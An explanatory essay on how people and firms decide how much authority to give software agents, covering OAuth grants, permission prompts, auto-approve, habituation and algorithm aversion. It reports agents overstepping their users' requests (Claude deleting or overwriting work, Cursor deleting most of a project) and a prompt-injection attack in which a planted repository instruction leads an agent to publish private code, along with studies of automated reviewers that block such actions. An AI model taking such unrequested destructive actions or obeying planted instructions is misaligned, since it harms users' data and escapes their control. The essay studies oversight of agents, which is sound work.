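# How users and firms decide how much authority to give software agents

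## What it means to give software authority, and when a grant is well judged

A software agent is a program that takes actions for a person or a firm. Some agents follow fixed rules, like a bot that copies figures from invoices into an accounting system every night. Others run on AI models that choose their own steps. Both kinds need authority, which here means the data an agent may read, the actions it may take, and how long it may do these things without asking again. People and firms grant authority by approving access screens, answering prompts, setting rules in advance and giving bots their own accounts. Researchers in psychology, economics and computer security have studied how well people and firms do this and have reached quite different conclusions.

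Before an employee can connect Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to her work Gmail account, an owner of the company's Claude account must enable Gmail, according to Anthropic's setup instructions for the plans it sells to organizations. The employee then selects Gmail, signs in to Google and grants the permissions on the screen. Anthropic's *Gmail*, the page that describes the connection, lists what Claude can then do: search and read messages, draft, send, reply, forward, mark mail as spam, and create labels and filters. By default, Claude needs her approval each time it sends, replies or forwards, except in a setting called Auto mode. If she asks it to answer a supplier, for example, a prompt appears for her to approve the reply before Claude sends it. The owners of the company's account decide whether employees may let these actions run without the prompts.

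Giving the AI access to email involves four separate decisions. The first is whether to delegate any correspondence at all, and the second is which data and actions to open. The third is how long the access should last, which quite possibly nobody in the story has thought about. The fourth is how closely to watch the assistant, which comes up again with every prompt. Someone can make one of these decisions well and another badly. The employee might read every outgoing email with care and still leave the connection open for years after she has stopped using the assistant.

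### From the access screen to auto-approve

The permissions she granted on Google's screen work through OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on an account at another without sharing the password. Before OAuth, an app that needed access to someone's email had to ask for the password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the standard, describes the problems this caused. The app stored the password, typically in readable form, and could reach everything the password opened. The user could shut out one app only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too.

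With OAuth the sequence runs like this:

1. The assistant sends the employee's browser to Google with a request for one or more scopes. A scope is a named bundle of access, such as reading all email. OAuth does not define any scopes. The company that runs the accounts usually writes them, and an app can ask only for the bundles on offer.
2. Google signs her in and shows a consent screen. She approves each scope individually, according to Google's *How user authorization works*. Not every provider works this way. When a firm connects ChatGPT to Microsoft's Outlook, the administrator sees a single request with no separate checkboxes, and can accept all of it or cancel, as OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* explains.
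3. Once she approves, Google issues a temporary code, and the assistant exchanges it for an access token, a string of characters that stands for what she has granted. The assistant presents the token with each request to Gmail. Gmail checks the token and serves the request, and she plays no further part.
4. Access tokens expire soon, which limits the damage if one leaks. But Google can also issue a refresh token, and the assistant can trade that for new access tokens without going back to her.
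5. Access ends when she revokes it, when the refresh token expires, or when the provider cancels it.

These steps don't require her to choose an end date. Hardt and colleagues let the provider decide how long a refresh token lasts, and give the example of a token that renews itself as long as the app uses it at least once every seven days. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026), a proposal for giving users finer control, reports that most providers withdraw an app's access only after it has left the data untouched for six months, and that a few never do. An assistant in daily use therefore usually keeps its access until someone remembers to revoke it.

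Firms can also give software authority through a service account, which belongs to an application rather than a person. When a program uses one, it proves its identity with its own key, and Google doesn't ask any user for consent. Whoever sets up the account decides in advance what it can access.

Permission prompts come later, while the agent is working, and each covers one action. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes a typical one. ChatGPT explained what it was about to do and offered the reporter two choices, Allow and Deny. The reporter clicked Details, read the exact text of the email, and then clicked Allow. The message arrived seconds later, but without its attachment, which ChatGPT failed to send. The reporter could have clicked Allow without opening Details, and the outcome would have been the same.

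With a standing rule, a user answers a whole class of permission prompts in advance. In ChatGPT, OpenAI offers "Always ask", which covers reading as well as changes, and "Allow read actions", under which ChatGPT reads freely but asks before changing anything. Under "Allow low-risk actions", ChatGPT approves low-risk actions automatically, so the user also delegates the decision about which actions are low-risk. The broadest setting is auto-approve, under which the agent acts without a human answering each prompt. OpenAI calls its version "Allow all actions", warns that it carries elevated risk, and leaves it out of the standard controls that apply to a whole account or workspace.

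Google's servers enforce the scope whatever the assistant does, but the assistant's own software produces the prompt, and Gmail would accept a valid token whether or not anybody had clicked Allow. So the employee who grants permission to send email and relies on prompts to supervise it has given the agent the power to send, and that supervision is only as reliable as the agent's software and her own attention.

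### Levels of automation

Engineers described arrangements like these long before AI assistants existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea of graded levels to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reproduces a later version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves. Level 6 gives the human a limited time to veto. At level 7 the computer acts and then reports what it did, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

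A permission prompt is level 5. Auto-approve moves the same action to level 7 or higher, depending on what the agent reports afterwards. An assistant can operate at several levels at once, since its user may let it label messages freely but still approve every email it sends. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also distinguished gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and a system can automate each of these to a different degree. Describing an agent's autonomy with a single number therefore leaves out most of what its user decided.

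Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, build a shorter scale around the role left to the user. An operator directs everything the agent does. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with it. A consultant supplies preferences and expertise while the agent leads. An approver is consulted only in specified risky situations, and an observer can only monitor. They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. A program that runs unattended all day with only a calculator has a lot of autonomy but can do very little, while an agent with many tools that keeps stopping to consult its user can do a lot but has little autonomy. The distinction seems right, and it means that someone has to decide whether a better agent should get more authority.

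### Using automation too much, and too little

People can get that decision wrong through overuse or underuse. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse". Their third term, "abuse", covers managers and designers who automate a job without regard for the effects on the people who have to work with the result.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it flew an Airbus A320 into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators, on the other hand, rejected automated controllers and lost the potential benefits. Underuse of this sort rarely makes the news because it doesn't cause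 a dramatic accident, so the famous cases may not show how common each error is.

Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, a distinction missing from many discussions of AI. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, an employee with doubts about an assistant may click Allow all day because she has work to finish. A survey of how far people trust agents is therefore weak evidence of how much authority they hand over.

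### Who is really deciding

The prompt gives the employee the final say on each email, but she may not control what goes out. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In their model a boss and a subordinate have to pick a project from several that look alike until somebody investigates. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and raising E costs her effort. The subordinate learns it with probability e. If the boss is informed she picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number of at most 1 that measures how far their interests agree. She accepts it, since a blind choice of her own might turn out worse. If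 neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − (the cost of her effort).

The middle term is the interesting one. There the boss has the formal authority and the subordinate has the real authority.

Rubber-stamping can be reasonable in this model. The derivative of the boss's payoff with respect to E, which measures the benefit of being better informed, is B × (1 − eα). This is small when the subordinate is well informed (high e) and wants roughly what she wants (high α). But Aghion and Tirole show that a boss with too many decisions under her formal authority ends up approving many projects that are not the best ones for her, because she has little time to learn about any of them. Urgency has a similar effect. Someone supervising a fast software agent that asks a lot of questions can face both conditions.

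Only part of the theory applies to software agents. Much of it concerns initiative, and holds that subordinates work harder at finding good projects when they expect the boss not to overrule them. There is no obvious reason to think software puts in less effort when a user denies its requests. The part about information does apply, because someone who approves nearly everything an agent proposes, without finding out what it is, keeps only formal authority.

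A high approval rate does not by itself prove that users are approving prompts without checking them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor whose users approved 93 percent of the prompts from its coding agent. Users who approve everything without checking would produce a figure like that, but so would attentive users whose agent seldom proposes anything wrong. Telling the two apart requires knowing how users respond when the agent proposes something harmful.

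### Three tests of a grant

Calibration is how closely the authority a person grants follows the agent's reliability, the harm an action could do, and what the task needs. Lee and See use the word more narrowly, for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, which is roughly the reliability part. They add two related measures. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates better automation from worse. Specificity is whether the person trusts particular functions at particular times or the system as a whole. If an employee sees Claude summarize long threads correctly for a month and concludes from this that it can also negotiate with suppliers, her trust has low specificity.

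How much authority an agent gets should depend on its reliability, the size of the possible harm, and how easily someone can reverse it. The same error rate can be trivial for one action and unacceptable for another. A wrong label on a message can be fixed in seconds, but an email with confidential prices can't be taken back once it has gone to the wrong customer. ChatGPT's option to read without asking and ask before changing is a crude version of this test, because an agent that has read something private can later repeat it.

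An agent can pass both of those tests and still hold access it has no use for. Security engineers use the term least privilege for the principle that a program should hold only the access its task requires. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that a user connects to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in folders called repositories. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which requires only two read-only tools and access to that repository. A common type of broad token instead gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach.

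The surplus matters because an agent's reliability depends partly on what it reads. In an attack like the one Parkinson and colleagues describe, a malicious instruction in a public repository leads an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. Limiting the agent to read-only access to that one repository would prevent this. Email carries the same risk because anyone can send the employee a message, and the assistant may read it. But users often cannot choose a narrower grant. Li and colleagues judged that 50 of 62 apps connected to Google accounts requested more access than their functions needed.

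The tests can conflict. The GitHub user's next task might be to fix a broken program, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve another repository. Fitting access to each task means more requests for permission, and the more requests users get, the less attention they give to the riskier ones. A grant that looks too broad for today's task may be reasonable if it avoids a week of interruptions, depending on what those interruptions would achieve.

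A grant of authority is well judged if it was sensible given what the person could know when making it. Because sensible grants occasionally end in disaster and reckless ones usually turn out fine, a single incident is weak evidence of how well someone judges. Good judgment shows in a pattern of granting less authority when the risk is higher, over many decisions.

### When looking pays

A simple rule makes the value of interruptions explicit. Reviewing an action before it runs pays when

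h × L × d > c

where h is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it is, d is the share of harmful actions that the review catches, and c is the cost of looking. The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average.

Suppose one in every 1,000 emails the assistant drafts would cause $5,000 of harm if sent, and looking at a prompt takes 50 cents' worth of the employee's time. Without review, the expected loss is $5 per email. The value of a review then depends entirely on d.

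| Share of harmful emails caught (d) | Loss prevented per review | After the $0.50 cost of looking | Expected loss that remains, plus the cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $4.50 | +$4.00 | $1.00 |
| 0.136 | $0.68 | +$0.18 | $4.82 |
| 0.05 | $0.25 | −$0.25 | $5.25 |

The values of h, L and c are invented, but an experimenter can measure d by planting harmful actions among ordinary ones and counting how many of the harmful ones people stop. With the invented values, the break-even point is d = 0.1. A reviewer who catches fewer than one in ten harmful emails would do better to switch the prompts off or, more sensibly, take away the permission to send.

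The employee can use the last column to decide whether to delegate at all. If having the assistant send an email saves the employee $3 of effort, delegating makes sense with a careful reviewer, for whom the total risk and trouble comes to $1, but not with either careless reviewer or with no review. Narrowing the grant also reduces risk, by lowering L. An assistant that can write only to colleagues has a lower L whether or not anyone is paying attention.

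The rule ignores the loss from blocking a harmless action by mistake, and it assumes that catching a harmful action prevents the whole loss. More seriously, it treats d as fixed, when d probably depends on how often the prompts come. If one email in 1,000 is harmful, the other 999 prompts are false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley say false alarms are a common reason people stop using a warning system, and they blame designers who set the alarm without considering how rare the danger is. People who stop heeding permission prompts end up relying too much on the agent.

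Another example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the assistant takes 100 actions in a week: ten emails like those above, and 90 label changes with an expected harm of one cent each. If the employee reviews only the emails and catches 90 percent of the harmful ones, she comes out $40 ahead. If she has to answer all 100 prompts, and the volume lowers her catch rate to 5 percent, she ends up about $47 behind. The extra prompts leave her less safe and take more of her time. Experiments are needed to find out whether real catch rates fall like this.

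There are four competing views of how people and firms actually grant authority to software agents. The first is that people grant too much, approving requests they have not examined and leaving agents with access that nobody monitors. The second is that people grant too little, keeping work that software would do better, especially after they have seen it make a mistake. The third is that people fit the grant to the task reasonably well, giving authority more freely where errors would do less harm. The fourth is that the user's judgement matters little, because access scopes and default settings largely determine the grant before the user makes any decision.

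## The view that people approve too much without looking

The argument that people grant too much authority comes mainly from usable security, the field that studies how people deal with passwords, warnings and permissions. Researchers in the field usually blame the prompts rather than careless users. They argue that permission prompts appear often, that nearly all of them concern harmless actions, and that few people can identify the exceptions from the text on the screen. People therefore learn to click Allow by habit, and they approve the rare harmful action along with the rest.

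The habit of approving prompts without reading them is hard to fault, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a programmer's coding agent produces 200 prompts a day, and each takes 15 seconds to read properly. Reading them all takes 50 minutes a day. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, she will meet one about every 50 working days, after more than 40 hours of reading. That much reading isn't worthwhile if the dangerous command would delete a folder she has backed up, but it is well worthwhile if the command would wipe the customer database. She has to decide how to handle prompts without knowing which kind of command she will meet.

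People can approve a harmful request because they didn't read it, or because they read it and didn't understand it. More careful reading would help only with the first problem. Researchers who studied early smartphones found that both problems were common.

### Install screens on Android phones

In 2011, Android phones showed a list of permissions before installing an app, and the owner could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues asked 308 owners what they had looked at before their most recent download. Only 17.5 percent mentioned permissions. Because people tend to exaggerate their caution in surveys, the researchers also met 25 owners in a coffee shop and watched them install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security. Of the 24 who had installed an app without help before, four looked at the permissions,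 ten knew the list existed but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it. Three of the people who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped.

The survey also contained three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. Eight of the 302 people who answered all three, or 2.6 percent, got them all right. The scoring was strict, since an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of all answers contained at least one correct option. But people also did badly in person. When the researchers asked 25 owners whether an app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge, nine answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. The wording on the screen caused some of the confusion. For example, many people thought the permission to place phone calls, listed under "Services that cost you money",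 allowed an app to charge their credit card.

People claimed to be much more cautious than they could back up. In the survey, 57 percent said they had turned down an app because of its permissions, but when the researchers asked for details in the interviews, only five of 25 people could give them.

These figures are dated, because many apps now request permissions when they first need them instead of all at once. Felt and colleagues also found that five of the 25 people had paid attention to permissions at least some of the time and understood them reasonably well. They hoped these users could protect others by writing reviews of suspicious apps. This approach doesn't suit software agents as well, because thousands of people may install the same app, but usually only one person sees the prompt for a particular command.

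### Habituation

The three owners who had given up reading the list fit the well-known pattern of habituation, in which people respond less to something the more it repeats. On the usual account, the brain automatically compares each new warning with a stored model of earlier ones, and if the two match, it relies on the model and gives the warning less attention. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people as they looked at security warnings and found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped dramatically after only the second exposure.

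Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested whether people go on to make worse decisions, which a brain scan can't show. Their three-week field experiment, reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), involved 102 American university students. Each weekday the students had to install and rank three apps on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before starting, they passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. The instructions warned that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many apps with these permissions.

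The students turned down 87 percent of the apps with a forbidden permission at the start and 64 percent by the end. They had unusually good reasons to keep reading the warnings, since they knew exactly what to look for, saw only about five a day, and found a forbidden permission in more than a third of them. Users of coding agents get many more prompts and have much less reason to expect trouble from any one of them.

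Boredom with a daily chore can't fully explain why the students refused less often over time. About half always saw warnings with the same design, and their refusal rate fell to 55 percent. The others had the same chore and rules, but the appearance of their warnings kept changing, and their rate fell only to 76 percent. Refusals also recovered somewhat after a day or more without warnings, as habituation theory predicts, but not enough to stop the overall decline.

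Habituation can also spread to warnings a person has never seen. Vance, Eargle and colleagues, in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), paid 600 people online to sort pictures into cartoons and photographs, with ten seconds for each. After each picture, they had to click a button to dismiss a box showing their score. Most then saw one of several security warnings, either after the first picture or after dismissing 14 score boxes. One warning was a permission request that looked much like the score box. About a quarter of the people who saw it after the first picture accepted it, compared with a little under half of those who had dismissed 14 boxes. Acceptance of another similar-looking warning also rose, but by less. The researchers found no such rise for two messages that looked different.

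They also tested whether people were just tired, by showing some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead of the warning. People didn't dismiss the duck faster after 14 score boxes than at the start, as tired people should have. So approval fatigue, the usual name for the decline in attention as permission prompts repeat, may have little to do with being tired. Approval fatigue is a particular problem for software agents because a request to delete a database typically appears in the same box, with the same buttons, as a request to list some files.

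### Browser warnings that people heeded

By 2013, many security experts believed that people ignore every security message. Felt, who had led the Android study, and Akhawe tested this belief against real behaviour in *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013). Using data that Firefox and Chrome users had agreed to share, they measured how often people clicked through warnings and continued to the website. The data covered 25.4 million warnings.

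| Reason for the warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. This pattern makes sense because warnings about malicious software and fake sites were almost never wrong, while many identity warnings were false alarms caused by badly configured servers. Among Chrome's identity warnings, people clicked through the most common type 82 percent of the time and a rarer one, for expired certificates, 57 percent of the time. They also decided faster on the common type. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues later found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that people's browsing history affected whether they heeded Chrome's warnings about malicious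 software, which suggests they weren't clicking blindly.

A browser shows these warnings because it has already found something suspicious, and they advise the user to leave. An agent's software shows a permission prompt because the action belongs to a class that needs approval, and most actions in that class are fine. Refusing a prompt is also more disruptive, since it holds up the user's own work, whereas someone who leaves a suspicious website can often find another. The browser results contradict the claim that people never look, but they fit the usable-security argument about false alarms, because people heed alarms that are rare and usually right, unlike permission prompts.

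### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of the usable-security argument on prompts from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

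Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked the command. The block rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated reviewer, an AI model that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes. The reviewer blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, and did equally well regardless of session length. Anthropic reports two of the four combinations below, and the other two can be calculated from the totals.

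| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Reviewer allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

In the bottom row, testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the reviewer. Requiring both the reviewer and the tester to approve every command would therefore have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. People might do better if they saw only the few commands that a reviewer found doubtful.

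The testers are above the one-in-ten break-even point from the earlier email example at the start of a session, but below it after 50 prompts.

The fall from 17 to 5 percent looks like habituation, but it's less certain than the overall result. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers had reached 50 prompts or how the vendor chose when to make the switch. If the switch came after a set time, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts would tend to be the fastest clickers, who may have been careless from the start.

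Repetition within the session also doesn't explain most of the failure, because about 83 percent of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may already have had the habit from years of dismissing similar boxes. They may not have recognized the command as dangerous, or may not have cared because the files weren't theirs. A comparison group told to watch for dangerous commands would have helped separate these explanations, but Anthropic doesn't mention one.

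Older experiments on ordinary dialog boxes produced similar numbers. Vance and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, describe a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which only 14 percent of people immediately noticed that the content of a familiar dialog had changed. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds. The close match with Anthropic's figures is probably a coincidence, since the tasks were so different. But those researchers were not selling an automated reviewer, and they also found that most people miss a change in a familiar dialog.

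### How far the experiment carries over to real work

People behave differently in experiments, and research on browser warnings suggests how large the difference can be. Akhawe and Felt compared their field data with two laboratory studies of an earlier, very similar Firefox identity warning. Between 55 and 80 percent of people clicked through in the laboratory, compared with 33 percent in real life. In one of the studies, 46 percent of participants said afterwards that they had clicked because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Changes in the warning's wording may explain some of the gap, but Akhawe and Felt attribute part of it to the artificial setting.

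As a rough estimate, if Anthropic's setting inflated approvals in the same proportion, people doing their own work would approve between 36 and 52 percent of the dangerous commands instead of 86 percent, and would block roughly half to two thirds. The automated reviewer would still block more. This adjustment probably overstates how many commands people would block, because a browser warning fills the page, while a dangerous permission prompt looks like all the others. Still, the 13.6 percent block rate is not a fixed property of people, since lay users in another experiment blocked far more.

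The unfamiliar projects also matter because a programmer working on her own code knows what she asked for and what she could safely lose, while the automated reviewer has to infer it. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports on 52 real cases of overreach, in which Claude tried something dangerous that went beyond what its user had asked for. The reviewer of the time let 17 percent of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had correctly identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat the request "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the project's history.

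In the experiment, the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers had no plans of their own for the project. Both conditions favour the software, which is good at spotting dangerous commands but less good at inferring what somebody wanted. In the same post, Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode, the setting that uses the reviewer, is "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks every action carefully. In its August announcement, the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

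Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the agent, and it published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It designed the comparison, and its account doesn't list the commands. These are good reasons for someone else to repeat the experiment, but they don't make it likely that the true order is the reverse. The gap was 75 percentage points, so a biased design could have widened it a lot without changing the order.

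Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own settings, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The auto-mode figure would also be lower if the safety systems were more likely to flag harmless sessions in auto mode, even if that mode were no safer.

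### Approval rates and workarounds in Claude Code

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. In March 2026 it had put the figure at 93 percent. But attentive users of a reliable agent would also approve nearly everything, as the automated reviewer does. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. The reviewer approves a larger share of actions than users do, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that users approve without looking.

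The rise from 93 to 97 percent is just as ambiguous. Standing rules make it even harder to interpret, because each rule a user makes removes some routine requests from the count.

Plans offer a more informative comparison. Claude Code can also present a written plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of these. They surely reject many because they prefer a different approach rather than because they see a danger, but people who reject that many are plainly reading them. A plan comes once per task, is written in ordinary language, and concerns something the user cares about. A prompt to approve a single shell command, a typed instruction to the computer's operating system, usually has none of these qualities. Users may approve commands without looking, but they have not stopped supervising the agent altogether.

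Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reports these figures for people who use Claude Code from the command line, and for its sessions:

- As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users had written at least one rule of their own that allows shell commands without a prompt. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
- Five percent allow any shell command at all. Another 43 percent have rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing, because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything.
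- Sixty-two percent have either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off.

These figures are better evidence of broad grants than the approval rate is, because a standing rule covers commands that nobody has seen yet. A programmer who is tired of prompts and allows Python has also allowed whatever Python program the agent writes next month. She may not realize how much she has permitted, since the rule names one familiar tool.

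Switching off the checks can be reasonable on a disposable machine with no passwords or valuable data, where an agent can do little harm and reading prompts would waste time. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the unchecked sessions ran on machines like that, so the figures show that users hand over a lot of authority, but not how often they hand over too much.

### Reports of damaged files

Some of these grants lead to harm. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026 for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, whose title refers to "YOLO mode", a popular name for auto-approve. The reports cover 13 agents, including Claude Code, and most come from GitHub, where users post complaints about software. In 158 reports, an agent had done confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described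 a flaw without demonstrated harm.

The researchers identified the user's review of the agent's actions as a cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on auto-approve. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a sound decision, and a few reports had both problems. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its protection against deleting files so it could remove some duplicates. Cursor later deleted 90 percent of the project.

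The 31 reports of uninformative prompts suggest that failing to look isn't the only reason people approve too much. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but the file's name doesn't show what it contains, so a user who reads the whole prompt still can't tell whether the program will install a tool or steal her passwords. She could read the file first, but then she would be doing much of the work she had delegated.

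Many of the reports also had causes other than the user. The researchers traced 168 at least partly to the AI model, which had chosen a wrong action, ignored an instruction or obeyed an attacker. They traced 218 at least partly to the software around the model, whose safeguards had failed or didn't suit the task. The counts overlap because one report can have several causes. If an agent deletes a project under auto-approve, the agent has made a mistake even if the user should have checked its actions.

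The collection has serious gaps as a measure of risk. People post about disasters but rarely about sessions where nothing went wrong, and the researchers could only label what the posts mentioned. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its work. They conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. That's plausible, but reports of damage can't establish why people changed their settings.

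The 80 reports also can't be used to measure how dangerous auto-approve is. They make up 28 percent of the collection, but a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. If other agents' users behave similarly, auto-approve appears in the reports only slightly more often than in ordinary use. This comparison is very rough, because it mixes different products and periods, and because sessions without checks may run longer and attempt more. To calculate the risk, researchers would need to know how many unattended sessions ended without damage, and public complaints don't include that number.

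## The view that people hand over too little

Psychologists and economists who study delegation mostly worry that people delegate too little. In a typical experiment, a person can do a task herself or leave it to an algorithm or another person, and the researchers work out which choice would have paid better. People often make the worse choice. Few of these experiments involve permission prompts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies on predicting health and human behaviour, in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10 percent on average. Anthropic similarly argues that users allow its coding agent less autonomy than it can handle.

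People might keep work for themselves because they lost faith in a machine after one mistake, like being in control, or think they are better at the task than they are. They might also enjoy the work or be attached to their routines, as some office workers are when their firm brings in bots. Only some of these reasons involve a mistake. Someone who writes her own birthday messages because she enjoys it hasn't misjudged her software. So evidence that people keep a lot of work doesn't by itself show that they keep too much.

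### Seeing an algorithm make a mistake

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it outperforms people, especially after seeing it err. In the first of the five experiments that gave rise to the term, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 361 people in a university laboratory to act as admissions officers for a business school. Participants used real applications from past students to predict each student's percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model built from the same kind of data also made predictions.

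In a practice round, one group made forecasts for 15 applicants and saw how far off they were. Another group saw only the model's forecasts and the true results. A third group did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next ten applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

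The model was more accurate, missing by 23 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the people who saw both sets of forecasts. Choosing it would have earned the average participant $1.78 instead of $1.38, but people who had seen the model's forecasts were significantly less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. The same thing happened in a later experiment in which 1,036 people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, even though the model's errors there were about half as large as theirs.

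Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and 610 of them watched the model do better. Even these 610 tended to choose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable, since the researchers had described it as sophisticated and a participant might well have expected it to miss by less than 23 percentiles. The comparison people then made is harder to defend. Seeing the model's errors reduced their confidence in it, but seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves. Most of those who ended up equally confident in both still bet on the human.

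In the experiments, people who hadn't seen the model perform trusted it more than they trusted themselves, so the results don't show a general dislike of algorithms. The all-or-nothing choice may also have put people off using the model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst and his co-authors, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. This suggests that an employee who has seen her email assistant write one bad reply may keep using it if she can edit the drafts, but give it up if she must either trust it completely or write everything herself.

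### Paying to stay in control

The people who were equally confident in both and still chose the human may have wanted to decide for themselves. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) measured how much people will pay for control. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner answering a quiz question correctly, and said how likely they thought each was to succeed. If they had wanted only to maximize expected winnings, they would have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time. They did so 64.9 percent of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 percent of expected earnings to keep control. Overconfidence can't explain the gap, because the 56.4 percent figure is based on participants' own estimates.

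Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They compared the terms on which people would let somebody else decide with the value the same people put on plain lotteries with the same payoffs. A large majority valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them.

In both experiments, participants who didn't decide for themselves had to depend on another person, so the results might not apply to software. A later study, *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), suggests that they could apply. Its experiments in France and Japan separated three possible motives for wanting to decide: independence from other people, power, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. An employee who wants to rely on herself probably wouldn't be happy to let software decide, though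 one who only dislikes being controlled by a colleague might be.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a bargaining experiment with an AI model, comes closer to the choice that users of agents face. In the experiment, 243 people played three games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. The same model helped in a different role in each game. As an advisor, it recommended a move that the player could change. As a coach, it commented on the move the player had planned. As a delegate, it moved for the player, who had no veto. Players could also ignore the model and move by themselves.

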